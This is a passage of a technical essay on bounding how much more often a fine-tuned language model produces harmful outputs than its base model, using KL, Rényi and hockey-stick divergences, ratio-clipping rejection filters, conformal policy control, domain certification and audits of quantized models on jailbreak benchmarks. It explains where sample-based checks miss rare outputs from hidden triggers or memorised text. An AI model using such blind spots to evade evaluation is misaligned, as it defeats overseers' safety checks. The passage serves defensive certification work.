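If D₂ ≤ 1, clipping L at 12 removes at most e^(−11), or 0.00002 nats, from the KL. An evaluator can then clip L to the range from −10 to 12 and apply Hoeffding's inequality. With 100,000 samples, the total margin is 0.106 nats, about half the 0.21 nats from the same method with a cap of ln M = 1,000.

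The bound on harm improves much more. Write P(A) as the average under Q of p/q restricted to the harmful outputs A. Hölder's inequality gives

P(A) ≤ (E_Q[(p/q)^a])^(1/a) · Q(A)^((a−1)/a),

and since E_Q[(p/q)^a] = e^((a−1)D_a), this is

P(A) ≤ (e^(D_a) · Q(A))^((a−1)/a).

*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) calls this bound probability preservation. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) proves it from Hölder's inequality and includes infinite order, where it becomes P(A) ≤ M·Q(A). At order 2, with D₂ = 1 nat and Q(A) = 10⁻⁹, the bound on P(A) is √(2.718 × 10⁻⁹) = 5.2 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows how the bound changes with the order when the divergence is 1 nat.

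| Condition | Limit on P(A) when Q(A) = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| KL ≤ 1 | 5.9% |
| D₁.₁ ≤ 1 | 17% from the formula, 5.9% through KL |
| D₁.₅ ≤ 1 | 0.14% |
| D₂ ≤ 1 | 0.0052% |
| D₄ ≤ 1 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| D₁₀ ≤ 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ln M ≤ 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

For a fixed pair of distributions, D_a rises with a, so the highest order does not always give the best bound. For the Gaussian pair 1.14 standard deviations apart, D_a is 0.65·a. When Q(A) = 10⁻⁹, the bound on P(A) is tightest at a = 5.6, where it is 8 × 10⁻⁷. The largest possible P(A) is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, so the bound is close to exact.

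An evaluator who has a limit on D₂ gains little by also certifying the KL from samples, at least for rare harms. A certified KL limit of 0.1 nats still allows a harm rate of 0.68%, 130 times the limit from D₂ ≤ 1.

This assumption is strong, however. For the Student t and Gaussian pair, D_a is infinite for every a > 1, although the KL is only 0.65 nats. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that D_a is continuous in a wherever it is finite, and here it jumps from 0.65 to infinity at a = 1.

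Samples of P also estimate D_a less reliably than KL, because the exponential magnifies the upper tail. Suppose a system copies the base except for an output with L = 30 that it produces with probability 10⁻¹². That output adds only 3 × 10⁻¹¹ nats to the KL. But e³⁰ is about 10¹³, so the same output multiplies the average of p/q by almost 12 and raises D₂ from zero to about 2.5 nats. Any realistic sample would miss this output and give an estimate of zero for D₂.

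A limit on D_a has to come from a proof about the models, and the earlier example of small token-level changes provides one. Suppose every token's log ratio stays within ±0.05 in every context, a range of R = 0.1. Hoeffding's lemma gave a KL of at most R²/8 per token, and applying it again to e^((a−1)L) gives a Rényi divergence of at most a·R²/8 per token. These limits add up because each holds whatever came before, so D_a ≤ 1.25·a for 1,000 tokens. At order 4 and Q(A) = 10⁻⁹, the harm rate is at most 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. The same assumption earlier gave KL ≤ 1.25, which by itself allows a harm rate of 7.3%, and ln M = 50, which does not limit the harm rate at all.

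### Tying the variance to the KL

A fixed σ can be far too generous for a system very close to its base. Grünwald and Mehta consider a limit that shrinks with the KL,

E[L²] ≤ B·KL,

and prove that it implies their witness condition, under which values of L up to a threshold u carry at least a fixed share s of the KL. The argument takes one line. For L > u we have L ≤ L²/u, so values above u contribute at most E[L²]/u, which is at most (B/u)·KL. The share is therefore at least s = 1 − B/u. With B = 5 and u = 50, values up to 50 nats carry at least 90% of the KL, so an evaluator can divide an upper bound on E[min(L, 50)] by 0.9 and have a valid bound on KL. Heavy tails are allowed as long as the second moment is finite.

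For a Gaussian L, the ratio E[L²]/KL is 2 + KL, so B = 5 is a large enough bound when the KL is below 3 nats. For the system that emits the improbable string in 1% of runs, the ratio is about 1,340, close to the value of L on the string itself. In general, the ratio is roughly the size of the L values that make up most of the KL, so choosing B = 5 means assuming that outputs with L in the hundreds contribute little to the KL.

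An exponential upper tail also gives a witness condition. Grünwald and Mehta show that its threshold grows only logarithmically as the KL shrinks. If D₂ ≤ 1, the mean excess of L over u, E[max(L − u, 0)], is at most e^(1−u). For a KL of 0.1 nats and u = 4, this is at most half the KL, so E[min(L, 4)] is at least half the KL. For a KL of 0.01 nats, the bound gives the same guarantee at u ≈ 6.3.

### Whether data can support the assumption

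A variance limit is a weaker assumption than light tails, and Wang and Ramdas describe it as more realistic and easier to verify. But samples can't verify it for log density ratios, because the same rare events that prevent us from upper-bounding KL from samples alone also raise the variance.

A tail-index fit uses the largest observed values to estimate how fast the probability of exceeding t falls as t grows. The Pareto shape diagnostic, which Aki Vehtari and colleagues developed to check averages that use density ratios as weights, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest ratios and reports its shape k. Moments of order below 1/k are finite under the fitted curve, so k above 0.5 indicates infinite variance. The same fit works on L directly. For the Student t and Gaussian pair, the true k is 2/3, and a fit to the largest 300 of 10,000 values should land near 0.7 with a standard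 error of about 0.1. That estimate would be a useful warning, since the sample average and standard deviation can look ordinary.

A low k is much weaker evidence. The fit assumes that the unseen tail continues the curve of the largest values seen, which is reasonable if one mechanism generates both. But a fine-tuned model's moderate log ratios may come from changes in tone and format, while its extreme ones come from a memorised passage or a response to a hidden trigger. The extreme ones would then form a separate cluster far beyond the fitted range. If the model emits such a passage once in a million runs, about 90% of evaluations with 100,000 samples will not contain it and will give the same k as a harmless model.

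Samples can still be used to reject a moment limit E[L²] ≤ V. Since L² is never negative, the tests of Zhu and Duchi apply to it as they did to L and give a lower confidence bound on E[L²] without any assumption about tails. If that bound exceeds V, the evaluator can reject the limit at the stated confidence.

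## Changing the deployed or base model so that the ratio is bounded

Every finite upper bound so far has depended on a cap on the ratio or a limit on its moments, and samples cannot confirm either. A developer who controls the system can enforce a cap with a filter that scores each output under both models before releasing it. Because the filter checks every output, it catches even rare strings above the cap that a test sample would miss.

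### Clipping the model

Choose a level β > 0 and deploy

p_β(x) = min(p(x), β·q(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ min(p(x), β·q(x)).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The numerator is at most β·q(x), so p_β(x)/q(x) ≤ β/Z for every output. Therefore KL(P_β||Q) ≤ ln(β/Z) and P_β(A) ≤ (β/Z)·Q(A), however heavy the tails of the original L are.

A developer can sample from P_β without knowing Z, by rejection sampling:

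1. Draw x from P.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, β·q(x)/p(x)).
3. If it fails, discard it and start again.

The probability that one pass draws x and accepts it is p(x)·min(1, β·q(x)/p(x)) = min(p(x), β·q(x)). Accepted outputs therefore follow P_β, and the acceptance rate Z is the sum of these probabilities over all x. The filter rejects a draw with probability Σ (p(x) − β·q(x)), summed over the outputs where p exceeds βq. This sum is the hockey-stick divergence E_β(P||Q), the largest value of P(A) − βQ(A) over all events A, so Z = 1 − E_β(P||Q).

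The table applies this to the chatbot with three possible replies, where q = (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and p = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05).

| β | Z | Cap β/Z | Helpful answer | Refusal | Harmful answer | KL from the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 2.06 | 82.5% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.134 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 78.9% | 19.7% | 1.32% | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 1.10 | 65.9% | 33.0% | 1.10% | 0.008 |

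At β = 2, the filter clips only the harmful answer, and the resulting harm rate is exactly the cap times the base's 1%. Lower values of β also clip the helpful answer. At β = 0.385, the smallest ratio in the example, P_β equals the base. Clipping changes the probability of any event by at most 1 − Z, so at β = 2 no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points.

One system described earlier emits an improbable string in 1% of runs and otherwise copies Llama 2-chat, and clipping the measurement gave it a false certificate. Clipping the model instead, at β = 2, cuts the string's probability from 0.01 to about 2e^(−1,340) and leaves the other outputs in their original proportions. The new system is almost identical to Llama 2-chat, and the filter discards 1% of drafts.

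Rejection sampling reproduces a target distribution exactly only if the threshold bounds the ratio everywhere. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that otherwise the accepted samples follow a different distribution. When the goal is a certificate, the filter is meant to change the distribution.

### How much a cap costs on a tuned model

The GPT-2 model tuned towards positive film reviews had a KL of 6.76 nats from its base, and the bulk of its L looked roughly Gaussian. For a Gaussian L with mean κ and variance 2κ, and with c = ln β,

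1 − Z = Φ((κ − c)/√(2κ)) − e^c·Φ(−(κ + c)/√(2κ)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. The table uses κ = 6.76 and a base harm rate of 10⁻⁹.

| ln β | Acceptance rate Z | Drafts per output from P | Drafts per output from Q | Limit on P_β(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 2.4 | 350 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 87% | 1.15 | 25,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 15 | 99.3% | 1.01 | 3.3 million | 0.33% |

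Without clipping, harm could occur in up to 36% of runs even if the KL were known to be exactly 6.76 nats. Clipping discards about one draft in eight and lowers this limit to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The result depends little on the Gaussian assumption. If outputs with total probability 0.001 had far larger values of L than expected under a Gaussian, Z would fall by about 0.001 and the cap would barely change.

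In the fourth column, the developer drafts from the base instead and accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/(β·q(x))). The accepted outputs have the same distribution, but the acceptance rate is Z/β. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes low acceptance as the main difficulty of rejection sampling, because the largest density ratio often grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

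### Limiting the number of attempts

The cap β/Z depends on Z, and Z varies with the prompt. On a prompt where nearly everything P writes is something the base would not write, Z might be 10⁻⁴, and the cap would then be 10,000β. A developer can estimate Z from the share of accepted drafts, but can also remove the dependence by allowing only T drafts and returning a fresh sample from the base if all of them fail. Each draft yields x with probability at most β·q(x) and the final sample yields it with probability at most q(x), so

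p_new(x)/q(x) ≤ T·β + 1

for every prompt and every P. With T = 1 and β = 2 the cap is 3.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes a version that drafts from the base model. It takes N samples, accepts each with probability min(w/M, 1), where w is the density ratio of the target policy to the base and M is a truncation level, and returns one more base sample if none is accepted. The output is always one of N + 1 draws from the base, so its density ratio to the base is at most N + 1, even if w is computed wrongly.

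The idea of filtering a model against a trusted one reached language models through copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, measured how far a model strays from a "safe" model that never had access to a given work. They trained one image model on a dataset containing many copies of two pictures, and two more on disjoint halves of the data, so that each half held only one of the pictures. Each half-model memorised its own picture. Their algorithm, CP-k, caps the full model's ratio to both half-models at once. The result therefore satisfies

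P_β(A) ≤ (β/Z)·min(Q₁(A), Q₂(A)),

and each picture is very rare under one of the two. The same inequality would help with safety if a developer had two bases with different flaws.

### Conformal policy control

A developer still has to choose β. In the method of Prinster and colleagues, conformal policy control, data from the safe policy determine the choice. The user states a tolerance τ for the expected loss, where the loss of an output might be 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it does not. The method makes these assumptions:

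- The true expected loss of the safe policy is at most τ.
- Every loss lies between 0 and a known B.
- Every policy involved has computable probabilities and can produce whatever the others can. Mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimised one helps to ensure the second condition.
- The distribution of prompts does not shift between calibration and deployment.

Calibration starts from the smallest β and works upwards. At each β, every recorded output gets a weight equal to its probability under the clipped policy divided by its probability under the policies that generated the data. The method adds one imaginary output with the worst loss B and the largest weight, then computes the weighted average loss. It selects the last β before this average first exceeds τ. Choosing among many candidates by estimated risk would ordinarily favour those whose estimates are too low. Adding the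 imaginary output and requiring the average to stay within τ at every smaller β make a guarantee possible for the selected β.

Take the three-reply chatbot, count a harmful answer as a loss of 1, and set τ = 0.03. Suppose 1,000 replies drawn from the base contain 600 helpful answers, 390 refusals and 10 harmful answers. Once β is above 1.34, each harmful answer has weight β/Z, and the weights of all 1,000 replies sum to 1,000. The estimate is

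11·(β/Z) / (1,000 + β/Z),

which reaches 0.03 when β/Z = 2.73, or β = 2.67. The clipped chatbot then does harm in 2.7% of runs, compared with 5% before clipping.

The theorem bounds the expected loss of the deployed policy by

τ + max(τ, B − τ)·ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration point is replaced by another. The expectation averages over the calibration data too. In about 3% of calibrations the 1,000 base replies would include four harmful answers or fewer. The estimate for the unclipped chatbot would then be about 2.5% or lower, and the method would deploy it with its true harm rate of 5%. Prinster and colleagues contrast their guarantee with those of Seldonian algorithms, which keep a user's constraint with high probability but cannot rein in a model that someone else has already trained.

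The theorem controls the expected loss, not KL. Clipping caps the ratio at β/Z and therefore bounds KL, but the method does not choose β to achieve a particular KL. It also cannot calibrate for very rare harms. Even if none of the n samples is harmful, the imaginary output contributes roughly B/n or more, because its weight is at least 1. With B = 1, a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ would need about a billion calibration samples.

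The exact weights require an intractable sum over all orderings of the data, so the implementation treats past policies as a single mixture. It also estimates the largest weight from a sample maximum, which can miss extreme values. However, the clipping bounds the weights. If a share s of the calibration data comes from the safe policy, no weight can exceed β/(s·Z).

Three experiments test the method. The first tests the underlying calibration rule without clipping any policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and the rule chose a confidence threshold and dropped the claims below it. At every target from 0.5% to 10%, the share of remaining claims that were false was at or below the target. The rule kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods.

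In the second experiment, an algorithm chose which records to label next from datasets on robot arm motion, aerofoil noise and medical spending. It favoured the records it was least certain about, which a synthetic constraint often marked as infeasible. Clipping its choices against the distribution of the starting data kept violations at the 20% tolerance while prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without clipping.

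The third experiment is closest to language generation. A transformer with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens to maximise a score designed to resemble protein engineering, and preference optimisation updated it over 20 rounds. Without clipping, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Clipping held the infeasible share to the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final sequences than no clipping, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

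These tolerances suit mistakes that a designer can accept often, but they are far too loose to certify that the risk of catastrophe is low enough.

### Filtering against a guide model

Another use of the ratio is to keep a chatbot on its subject. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a capable model L with a small guide model G that has learned only from text in the intended domain. Their algorithm, VALID, draws a reply y of N tokens from L and accepts it if

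log₂( L(y|x) / G(y) ) ≤ k·N,

where x is the prompt. After T rejections it abstains. The theorem states that for every prompt x, the filtered system M satisfies

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·T·G(y).

The system outputs y on a given attempt only if it draws y, which has probability L(y|x), and accepts it, which requires L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·G(y). Each attempt therefore outputs y with probability at most 2^(kN)·G(y), and since there are at most T attempts, the total probability is at most T·2^(kN)·G(y). This bound does not depend on x, because the guide G does not take the prompt as input, so no jailbreak can raise it, including an instruction to repeat y word for word.

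This rule accepts or rejects outright, while P_β accepts borderline outputs with some probability. Emde and colleagues note that a probabilistic rule like one from Vyas and colleagues would give identical bounds and might better separate replies inside the domain from those outside it. The threshold grows with the length of the reply because the log ratio does. If L gives each token probability 0.1 and G gives it 0.05, the log ratio of an N-token reply is N bits, even if the reply belongs to the domain.

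The largest test used Llama-3-8B for medical questions, with a 184-million-parameter guide trained on PubMedQA. General-knowledge questions were the off-topic material. With k set so that the filter wrongly rejects 10% of on-topic replies, 95% of off-topic replies had a certified limit on their probability below 10⁻¹⁰. The same held for systems restricted to Shakespeare and to computer science news. In the medical test, the certified limit for the median off-topic reply was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that Llama gave it on an ordinary prompt. A threshold of k = 5.35 best separated the two kinds of reply, rejecting 99% of off-topic replies and 1% of on-topic ones.

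With a tighter certificate, the filter rejects more good answers. The next table gives scores on PubMedQA, where a question counts only if Llama answers it correctly and the filter accepts the correct full-length answer.

| Certified limit per off-topic reply | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The certificate limits the probability of each particular reply, but not the total probability of going off topic, which is a sum over every off-topic text. Emde and colleagues call that sum intractable and instead certify the worst reply in a finite test set. This gap matters because a forbidden answer can be phrased in so many ways. At k = 5.35, the factor 2^(kN) for a 100-token reply is about 10¹⁶¹, so the summed bound is below 1 only if the guide gives all off-topic texts of that length a combined probability below 10⁻¹⁶¹. VALID is therefore strong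 evidence that the model won't reproduce a known bad text verbatim, but much weaker evidence that it won't produce harmful text in general.

The filter may also accept an answer that is wrong for the question asked. For example, "once a year" is a good answer about filing tax returns, but the filter may accept it as an answer to how often one should shower. Emde and colleagues say that a guide with limited understanding usually cannot tell a sentence from its opposite, so VALID probably can't align a model, though it can block some of its responses.

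### Caps that come from the architecture

Some caps follow from how a language model turns scores into probabilities. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, describe the form that essentially all modern models share. After a context h, the probability of the next token y is proportional to exp(⟨φ(h), ψ(y)⟩), where φ(h) and ψ(y) are vectors and the inner product is the token's score, or logit. If φ never exceeds length r and ψ never exceeds length s, every logit lies between −rs and rs. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each next token then has probability at least

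e^(−2rs)/V.

If logits lie within ±20 and the vocabulary has V = 50,000 tokens, every token has probability at least e^(−50.8), so L is at most 50,800 nats for a 1,000-token output, a very loose bound.

Limiting the difference between the two models' logits is far more useful. If the developer clamps each logit of the deployed model to within δ of the base's logit for the same token and context, the log ratios of the possible next tokens span a range of at most 2δ. With δ = 0.05, the range is at most 0.1 in every context, which is the assumption behind the earlier limits of 1.25 nats on KL and 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ on harm. The drawback is that the deployed model can't raise any token's probability more than about 10% above the base's.

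### Smoothing the base

A developer can also leave the deployed model alone and raise the floor under the base, by replacing each next-token distribution q with

q̃ = (1 − w)·q + w/V.

Mixing a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, with weight w, into the model in the ratio's denominator gives every token a nonzero probability. With w = 10⁻⁶ and a vocabulary of 100,000, that probability is at least 10⁻¹¹, so no token's log ratio exceeds 25.3 nats.

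The certificate is now relative to the smoothed base, however, which is a different system from the original. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance that the smoothed base draws at least one from the uniform part is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000, or about 0.1%. Otherwise it behaves like the original, so its harm rate is at most Q(A) + 0.001. Most stray tokens would be no worse than a typo, but the bound has to allow for one that sets off a harmful continuation. If Q(A) is 10⁻⁹, smoothing raises the bound on the base's harm rate by a factor of a million. A ratio cap of 10 nats would limit the deployed model's harm rate to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ if it applied to the original base, but it gives no limit when applied to the smoothed one, because the resulting bound exceeds 1.

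A smaller w avoids most of this, because the floor depends only on log w. The last column multiplies the cap by 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, the 99.5% upper confidence limit on the probability of a set of outputs when none of 100,000 samples falls in it.

| Weight w per token | Largest log ratio per token | Cap for 1,000 tokens | Most that smoothing adds to base harm | Allowance for unseen outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
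| 10⁻⁶ | 25.3 nats | 25,300 nats | 10⁻³ | 1.3 nats |
| 10⁻⁹ | 32.2 nats | 32,200 nats | 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 nats |
| 10⁻¹² | 39.1 nats | 39,100 nats | 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 nats |

Moving from the first row to the last raises the KL by 0.8 nats and recovers nearly all of the base's safety. The certificate is still weak, because a KL of 2.1 nats from a base with a harm rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ allows harm in about 12% of runs. Smoothing makes the KL measurable but cannot replace a small cap on the ratio.

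### Per-token caps multiply

Clipping one token at a time lets a system show its answer as it writes, but the caps multiply over a text. A cap of 1.01 per token becomes a cap of 1.01^1,000 ≈ 21,000, or 9.95 nats, over 1,000 tokens.

| Cap per token | Total over 100 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens | Over 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.10 nats | 1.0 nats | 10 nats |
| 1.01 | 1.0 nats | 9.95 nats | 99.5 nats |
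| 1.1 | 9.5 nats | 95 nats | 953 nats |
| 2 | 69 nats | 693 nats | 6,931 nats |

With a base harm rate of 10⁻⁹, the cap of 1.01 stops giving any protection after about 2,080 tokens.

A flat cap on each token's ratio also suits some models badly. A cap of 1.01 forbids the few large changes that the Qwen team found after reinforcement learning, and leaves room for change unused at other positions. A limit on the whole output suits such a model better. The system adds up the log ratios of the tokens written so far and clips each next-token distribution so that the running total never exceeds c. This is always possible, because using the base's own distribution adds nothing to the total. Every finished text then has a ratio of at most e^c, and the system can use the c nats wherever they help most. It can also use them badly, as the simulated teacher that fell silent did with its 20 nats.

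### What clipping takes away

A cap limits good outcomes in the same way as bad ones. Suppose the base model solves some problem once in a million attempts and the tuned model solves it 90% of the time. For the set S of correct solutions, P_β(S) ≤ (β/Z)·Q(S), so preserving the 90% takes a cap of at least 900,000. The same cap lets a harm rate of 10⁻⁹ in the base rise to 0.09%. Clipping preserves most of the gains from training when training mostly shifted probability among things the base already did fairly often, but it removes most of a skill that the base almost never showed. No choice of β avoids this tradeoff, because the inequality holds for any system with that cap. A base that is already good at the task does help, because a smaller cap is then enough to preserve the skill.

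The filter can judge a draft only once it is complete, and it has to run both the base and deployed models on every draft. For a chat reply, this causes a delay and wastes some computation. For an agent that sends emails or moves money, the problem is more serious because discarding the transcript does not undo the actions. Such an agent needs a cap on the ratio for each action before it acts, and the bound for the whole episode is then the product of those caps.

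The filter also requires exact probabilities. If rounding or a mismatch between serving engines makes the computed log ratio too low by 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token output can pass the filter with a true ratio 22,000 times the intended level. The filter cannot be used on a pipeline whose output probabilities nobody can calculate. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio in such cases, but note that estimation error voids guarantees of this kind. Drafting from the base model avoids the problem, because an output chosen from N + 1 base samples has a ratio of at most N + 1 however poor the scores are. However, matching a cap of 25,000 this way can take up to 25,000 drafts for each output.

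## Bounding the mass of large ratios instead of their average

An evaluator can run the rejection filter on stored samples to measure how often it would reject, without changing the deployed system. At level β, the filter rejects an output x with probability max(0, 1 − β·q(x)/p(x)). However large its log ratio, a single output can add no more to the rejection rate than its probability under P. Samples can therefore bound the rejection rate from above, although they cannot bound KL.

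### Counting large ratios

The simplest version counts the samples whose log ratio exceeds a threshold c, fixed before sampling. The tail term for a clipped mean already used a limit on the exceedance probability P(L > c). After n samples with no exceedances, the evaluator can state with confidence 1 − α that

P(L > c) ≤ ln(1/α)/n.

For 100,000 samples and 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

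If the evaluator observes k exceedances, the limit is the exact binomial bound of Clopper and Pearson, the largest p for which k or fewer exceedances have probability at least α. To see that it is valid, let p₀ be the true exceedance probability, and let k* be the largest count for which k* or fewer exceedances have probability less than α under p₀. The bound falls below p₀ only if the evaluator observes k* or fewer exceedances, which happens with probability less than α. With 100,000 samples and 99% confidence, the limit is 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ for one exceedance and 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for ten.

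The proof makes no assumption about tails, so it covers systems whose KL is very large or infinite. The table uses the five pairs of distributions from the earlier comparison of tails.

| Deployed P and base Q | KL in nats | P(L > 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pair, 1.14σ apart | 0.65 | 0.007% |
| Student t (3) and Gaussian | 0.65 | 2.4% |
| Student t (2) and Gaussian | Infinite | 5.4% |
| Reply the base never gives, probability 0.001 | Infinite | 0.1% |
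| Laplace pair, 20 units apart | 19 | 99.97% |

The fourth system has an infinite KL, but it behaves differently from its base in only one run in 1,000. The Laplace pair has a bounded ratio, but nearly every output exceeds the threshold.

### From exceedances to a limit on harm

Let A be the set of harmful outputs. Those with L ≤ c have p(x) ≤ e^c·q(x), so together they have probability at most e^c·Q(A). The rest belong to the exceedances. Therefore

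P(A) ≤ e^c·Q(A) + P(L > c).

Suppose c = 5 nats, Q(A) = 10⁻⁹ and none of 100,000 samples has a log ratio above c. The first term is 148 × 10⁻⁹, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the second is at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. With 99% confidence, the deployed system does harm in at most about 5 runs in 100,000.

Even if the KL is known to be exactly 1 nat, harm could occur in up to 5.9% of runs, over 1,000 times as many. In that worst case, about 5,900 of 100,000 samples would have L near 17.9, so a sample without exceedances rules it out. The earlier KL certificate of 0.26 nats, from 100,000 samples of a system close to its base, still allows harm in up to 1.7% of runs, and it needed a proven cap on the ratio.

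For rare harms, then, an evaluator can gain by giving up KL. The advantage depends on how rare the harm is under the base.

| Base harm rate Q(A) | Limit on P(A) if KL is exactly 1 nat | Limit on P(A) with no L above 5 in 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 36% | None |
| 10⁻³ | 22% | 15% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 0.019% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.9% | 0.0046% |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.7% | 0.0046% |

The certificate does not bound the KL itself. Unseen outputs with total probability 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ and L of a million would add 46 nats to the KL. They cannot raise the harm limit, which already counts every unseen exceedance as harmful.

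A lower threshold gives a better limit as long as no sample exceeds it. The first term is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ at c = 10 and 3.3 × 10⁻³ at c = 15. An evaluator who doesn't know which threshold will suit the system can fix 20 in advance, give each a failure probability of α/20, and use whichever turns out best. If no sample exceeds a threshold, its limit rises only from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.6 × 10⁻⁵.

### The hockey-stick divergence

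Counting exceedances treats an output just above the threshold the same as one far beyond it. The filter is gentler, because it rejects an output with L = c + 0.1 only about 10% of the time. Its rejection rate at level γ = e^c is the hockey-stick divergence E_γ(P||Q), the largest value of P(A) − γQ(A) over all events A. For any A,

P(A) − γQ(A) = Σ over A of (p − γq) ≤ Σ over all x of max(p − γq, 0),

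and the event where p > γq attains the right-hand side. Pulling p out of the maximum gives an average under P, and pulling out q gives an average under Q:

E_γ(P||Q) = E_P[max(1 − γ·q/p, 0)] = E_Q[max(p/q − γ, 0)].

For the three-reply chatbot at γ = 2, only the harmful answer has p > 2q. Its contribution under P is 0.05 × (1 − 0.02/0.05) = 0.03, and under Q it is 0.01 × (5 − 2) = 0.03.

The definition gives the harm bound directly:

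P(A) ≤ γQ(A) + E_γ(P||Q).

For the chatbot's harmful answer this is 2 × 0.01 + 0.03 = 5%, exactly the true rate.

The two averages are equal, but only the one under P is easy to certify, because its values lie between 0 and 1 and an unseen output adds at most its own probability. Under Q, the values have no upper limit. Suppose the deployed system emits some string once in 1,000 runs with L = 20. The base emits it about twice in a trillion runs, so 100,000 samples from Q will almost certainly not contain it, and the estimate of E_γ from those samples is zero when the true value is close to 0.001. Among 100,000 samples from P, the string appears about 100 times.

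The evaluator can certify E_γ by running the filter's random accept-or-reject step on each sample from P and counting the rejections. The count is exactly binomial with rate E_γ, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies, as it did for exceedances. To avoid the added randomness, the evaluator can instead average the rejection probabilities and apply the empirical Bernstein or betting bound.

The GPT-2 model tuned towards positive film reviews is a harder case, because its KL from the base is 6.76 nats. If L is roughly Gaussian, about 1.25% of outputs exceed 15 nats and E_γ at that level is 0.72%. With Q(A) = 10⁻⁹, the limit on harm is 0.72% + 0.33%, or about 1.05%, compared with 36% from the KL. Estimating E_γ from 100,000 samples raises the limit only to about 1.1%. More samples would barely help, because about 1% of the tuned model's outputs are ones the base almost never produces. The filter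 at ln β = 10 limited harm to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ because it removes these outputs instead of measuring their probability.

### All values of γ together

Each γ gives one straight-line limit on P(A) as a function of Q(A). Kulynych and Asoodeh study the curve that all these lines trace together. Their integral probability boundary g(a) is the largest average that any function in a chosen family can have under P when its average under Q is at most a. For the family of all functions with values between 0 and 1, which includes every event, they prove that

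g(a) = the smallest value of E_γ(P||Q) + γa over all γ ≥ 0.

The worst event for a budget a consists of the outputs with the largest p/q, added in decreasing order until their total probability under Q reaches a. For the chatbot with a budget of 0.02, the harmful answer uses 0.01 and contributes 0.05 to the event's probability under P. Part of the helpful answer uses the other 0.01 at a ratio of 1.33 and contributes 0.013, so g(0.02) is 0.063. The same procedure gives the best test for telling P from Q, and g(a) is that test's detection rate at a false-alarm rate of a.

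A single number such as total variation (the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A)) discards most of this curve. In an example from Kulynych and Asoodeh, a classifier has 50% accuracy on a validation population whose three groups make up 70%, 20% and 10%. In deployment, they make up 40%, 20% and 40%. Total variation bounds the deployment accuracy between 20% and 80%, while the curve narrows that range to between 29% and 71%.

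Their algorithm for known densities samples from Q and needs a cap on the ratio p/q. They note that no distribution-free guarantee holds in general without one. Cutting the ratio off at B adds an error to the estimate proportional to the average of max(p/q − B, 0) under Q. That average is E_B(P||Q), so an evaluator who can also sample from P can bound it without a cap.

For best-of-N sampling, the earlier harm limit 1 − (1 − a)^N equals g(a) for every a when no two outputs tie on reward. The worst event consists of the top-ranked outputs, because the ratio grows with reward rank. For N = 10, Kulynych and Asoodeh find this limit 14 percentage points tighter than the one from KL and Pinsker's inequality at the least favourable base rate, and 83 points tighter at base rates near 0 or 1.

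Kulynych and Asoodeh compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version on another serving engine and two quantized versions (8-bit and 4-bit) to test whether a safety audit of the original carries over. They used 200 requests each from the safety benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT and 100 from JailbreakBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply complied with the harmful request.

For the unquantized version, the estimated limits on StrongREJECT stayed within 5 percentage points of the audited compliance rate. The quantized versions had wider limits, and for the 4-bit model on HarmBench, the measured rate came close to the lower limit. Kulynych and Asoodeh suggest treating a wide interval as a sign that the model needs a new audit. These limits are estimates, not certificates, because the samples came from the audited model and nobody had proved a useful ratio cap for 512-token replies.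 Even with samples from the deployed versions, 500 replies with no exceedance would only bound the exceedance probability at 0.92% with 99% confidence.

### Estimate, verify, release

Differential privacy rests on the same inequality. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record and every set A of outputs,

P(A) ≤ e^ε·Q(A) + δ,

where P and Q are its output distributions on the two datasets. For many common algorithms, researchers know one pair of distributions that is at least as far apart as any real pair. E_γ for that pair, with γ = e^ε, is a valid δ.

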